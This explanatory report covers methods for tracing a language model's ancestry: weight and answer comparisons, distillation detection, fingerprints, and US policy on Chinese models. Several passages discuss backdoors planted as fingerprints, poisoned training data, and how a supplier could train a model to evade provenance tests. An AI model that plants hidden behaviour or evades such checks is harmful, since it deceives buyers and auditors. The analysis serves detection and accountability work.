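If a weight is 2 in one parent, 7 in the other and 4 in the merged model, the parents' shares are 0.6 and 0.4. A real merge is noisier, so the tool finds the shares that best fit hundreds of thousands of weights. For one merge of three models, it estimated shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, while the published recipe was 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool needs a list of candidate parents, and if the true parent is missing from the list, it spreads the shares over more distant ancestors.

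The method can fail when a model has been changed in other ways. It found no match for SOLAR, whose developers had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48. At 4 bits per weight or fewer, it can identify the parent model but cannot distinguish a compressed copy from a lightly fine-tuned one.

A similarity score is also hard to interpret without scores from unrelated models. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of a Huawei model's weights and those of a Qwen model. Huawei denied having derived its model from Qwen. Bin Adil and Aamir note that people argued about the number for days, until someone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated pairs.

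### Comparing answers

If a supplier offers a model only as an online service, outsiders can't compare its weights with those of other models. They can still compare its answers, because a fine-tuned model tends to keep the response patterns of the model it was based on.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models random prompts and counted how often two models chose the same next token. They declared one model the parent of another only if the two agreed significantly more often than the suspected child did with any control model. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the parents they named were correct, and they found 80% to 90% of the true parent-child relationships.

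Using more prompts revealed more related models but also led to more mistakes, because with enough data the test picks up similarities between models that merely had similar training. The choice of control models mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the parents named in the more varied of the two collections were correct. Two unrelated medical models may agree often because they both learned medicine, and without medical models among the controls, that agreement would look like descent.

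In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) test whether one model was derived from another by looking for shared mistakes, since any two good models will share right answers. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they pick 40 that the possible parent answers wrongly, confidently and in the same way whatever the order of the options. They drop questions on which an unrelated model usually makes the same mistake. In one example, a fine-tuned Qwen model repeated 39 of its parent's 40 wrong answers, while a Qwen model of separate origin repeated 10.

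The researchers tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, which included fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled ones. With the threshold set so that at most 1% of unrelated pairs counted as matches, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs. The best of four older methods found 19.4%, but much of that gap came from differences in prompt format. When all the models received prompts in the same raw format, Stemma found 89.8% and the best older method found 81.6%.

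A test with a 1% false positive rate is less reliable when an examiner doesn't know which parent to suspect and has to check many. If the errors were independent, comparing one model with 37 possible parents would give at least one false match about 31% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁷). *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier tests for not controlling such errors and for naming a single parent when a merged model has several.

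Nobody in the *Stemma* or Nikolić experiments was trying to evade the test. A supplier who knew the questions came from a public exam could train the model to answer them differently.

### Distillation and planted fingerprints

Weight comparisons cannot detect distillation, because a student with its own starting weights contains none of its teacher's. Zhu and colleagues count such a pair as independent. *Stemma*'s benchmark has a "distillation" category, but it groups those models with the base they started from. A Mistral model trained on DeepSeek R1's answers, for example, counts as a relative of Mistral. A buyer who read "no DeepSeek ancestry" in such a result could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was not trained on DeepSeek's answers.

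*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes detecting distillation as "quite difficult" when the examiner has only the finished model. It is easier if the examiner also has an earlier version of the same model and can look for a shift towards a particular teacher between the two versions.

A developer can make its own model easier to trace later by planting a fingerprint in it. One way is to train the model to give a fixed response to a secret prompt. This is a backdoor, so fine-tuning or distillation may remove it for the same reasons they may remove a malicious one. Another way is to use a watermark, a statistical pattern in everything the model writes.

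*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested whether a watermark survives text distillation. The researchers had two watermarked teachers continue 40,000 snippets of web text and fine-tuned a Llama student on each teacher's output. Their detector flagged 79.2% of one student's texts and 81.1% of the other's. It also flagged 1.3% to 1.4% of texts from students of unwatermarked teachers, slightly above the intended 1%. Unlike the rare-trigger backdoors in earlier experiments, the watermark transferred, probably because it appeared throughout the students' training text, as a broad trait does.

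Checking this watermark requires the watermarked model itself. Fingerprints therefore mainly help a developer show that somebody copied its model. A buyer who wants to know where an unfamiliar model came from would need help from every developer whose model might be the source.

### Cursor's model and the House investigation

In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company that makes the programming tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2 without naming its base model. Within hours, a developer known as Fynn identified the base as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reports that Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displays it and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", where "rl" stands for reinforcement learning.

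Cursor confirmed this, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial arrangement with a hosting company. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi and that Cursor has not disclosed the extra data it used.

The discovery depended on a careless label. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and it soon did so again. Outsiders didn't have Composer 2's weights, so without the label they would have had to compare the models' answers, which might not have worked. Cursor says that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into its own training. That would make the additional training about three times as large as the original training, compared with 37.5% as large for Llemma.

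In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash to ask about their use of Chinese models. In November they reported that such use was widespread but "hard to track". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) explains that it is hard to track because anyone can download a developer's weights without a commercial relationship with the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, so an auditor would have found no evidence of Chinese models in their invoices.

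DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, which it defined as costing at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that was part of a larger system might take up to six months. A company can answer such questions only if it records the models it downloads, and even then it may not know what is inside a supplier's product. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

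### American outputs in Chinese models

Chinese models may also derive partly from American ones. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of collecting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the developers' strategy and says the developers used proxy services to get around American companies' access restrictions.

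The advisory reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. An American company then built Composer 2 on Kimi K2's successor and sold it. Calling Composer 2 either American or Chinese therefore leaves out part of its history.

Some details of the advisory are questionable, though they cast doubt on particular entries more than on its general claim. It dates DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download.

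Student models pick up their teachers' traits even from filtered text, so traits can pass from American models to Chinese ones or the reverse. For a buyer, this means a peculiarity in a Chinese model could come from an American teacher. The American company might not know, and the Chinese developer would have a strong reason not to admit it.

### Records of how a model was trained

Better records could settle some of these questions. Exact replay of training, as in *OPEN-1B*, gives an outsider the most, but a developer can offer something useful without publishing its data:

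1. Before training, it publishes a hash of the dataset and of the training code.
2. During training, it saves the weights at regular intervals and publishes their hashes too.
3. If a dispute arises, it shows the data, code and saved weights to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.
4. The auditor checks them against the hashes, then repeats selected stretches of the training.

The hashes reveal nothing useful about the data, but they prevent the developer from substituting a cleaner dataset after a complaint. They don't prove that the developer trained on the data it showed, so the auditor has to repeat some of the training. As with exact replay, spot checks can miss a brief intervention, and a match does not rule out poisoned data.

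Developers have several reasons to refuse. Their data and methods are trade secrets, and the data may include personal information or material that contracts forbid them to share. A full list of sources would also help copyright holders sue. The joint advisory suggests another reason, which is that disclosure would provide evidence against a developer that had trained on another company's outputs in breach of that company's terms.

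Some companies publish more. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA released training datasets and reinforcement learning recipes with two of its open models in March 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary may help copyright holders, but it is far too coarse to reveal a few hundred poisoned documents.

### Rules based on country of origin

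American restrictions have so far focused on government use. Texas banned DeepSeek from state-owned devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Congress later ordered the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the American approach as procurement bans, technical defences and support for domestic competitors rather than a general ban.

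A ban on DeepSeek's app keeps employees' prompts off the company's servers, but it doesn't cover an American supplier's product that contains a renamed DeepSeek model. The House committees want to cover such products too. Their 12 recommendations include a provenance standard, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal restrictions. They also want a programme to build American open-weight models, so that companies have an affordable alternative.

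The Trump administration has considered a milder measure, which would require companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that officials saw it as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions, and that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

Any of these rules needs a definition of a Chinese model. Composer 2 would presumably count, although an American company did most of the training. It is less clear whether a merge with a 10% Chinese share would. If the definition includes students distilled from Chinese teachers, enforcement will depend mainly on suppliers' declarations, because the available tests can't reliably detect distillation. If it excludes them, a supplier can avoid the rule by distilling, which might remove a backdoor but could leave a political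 slant.

Bans and public shaming also give suppliers a reason to hide a model's origin. A company that declares a Chinese base loses a contract it had a fair chance of keeping by staying silent. A disclosure rule works better if it applies to base models from every country and penalises false statements.

The main argument for considering a model's country of origin is that a government may be able to compel a developer under its control to plant hidden behaviour, and no scanner can reliably rule that out. For a weapons system or a power grid, where a mistake could be very harmful and alternatives exist, this is a reasonable ground for excluding a model even without evidence of a backdoor. But it is a poor ground for trusting models from elsewhere, because intruders and poisoned web text threaten American models too. A rule based only on nationality would admit an American model trained on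 data that included 250 poisoned documents, and reject a Chinese one whose developer had published all its data and let outsiders replay the training.
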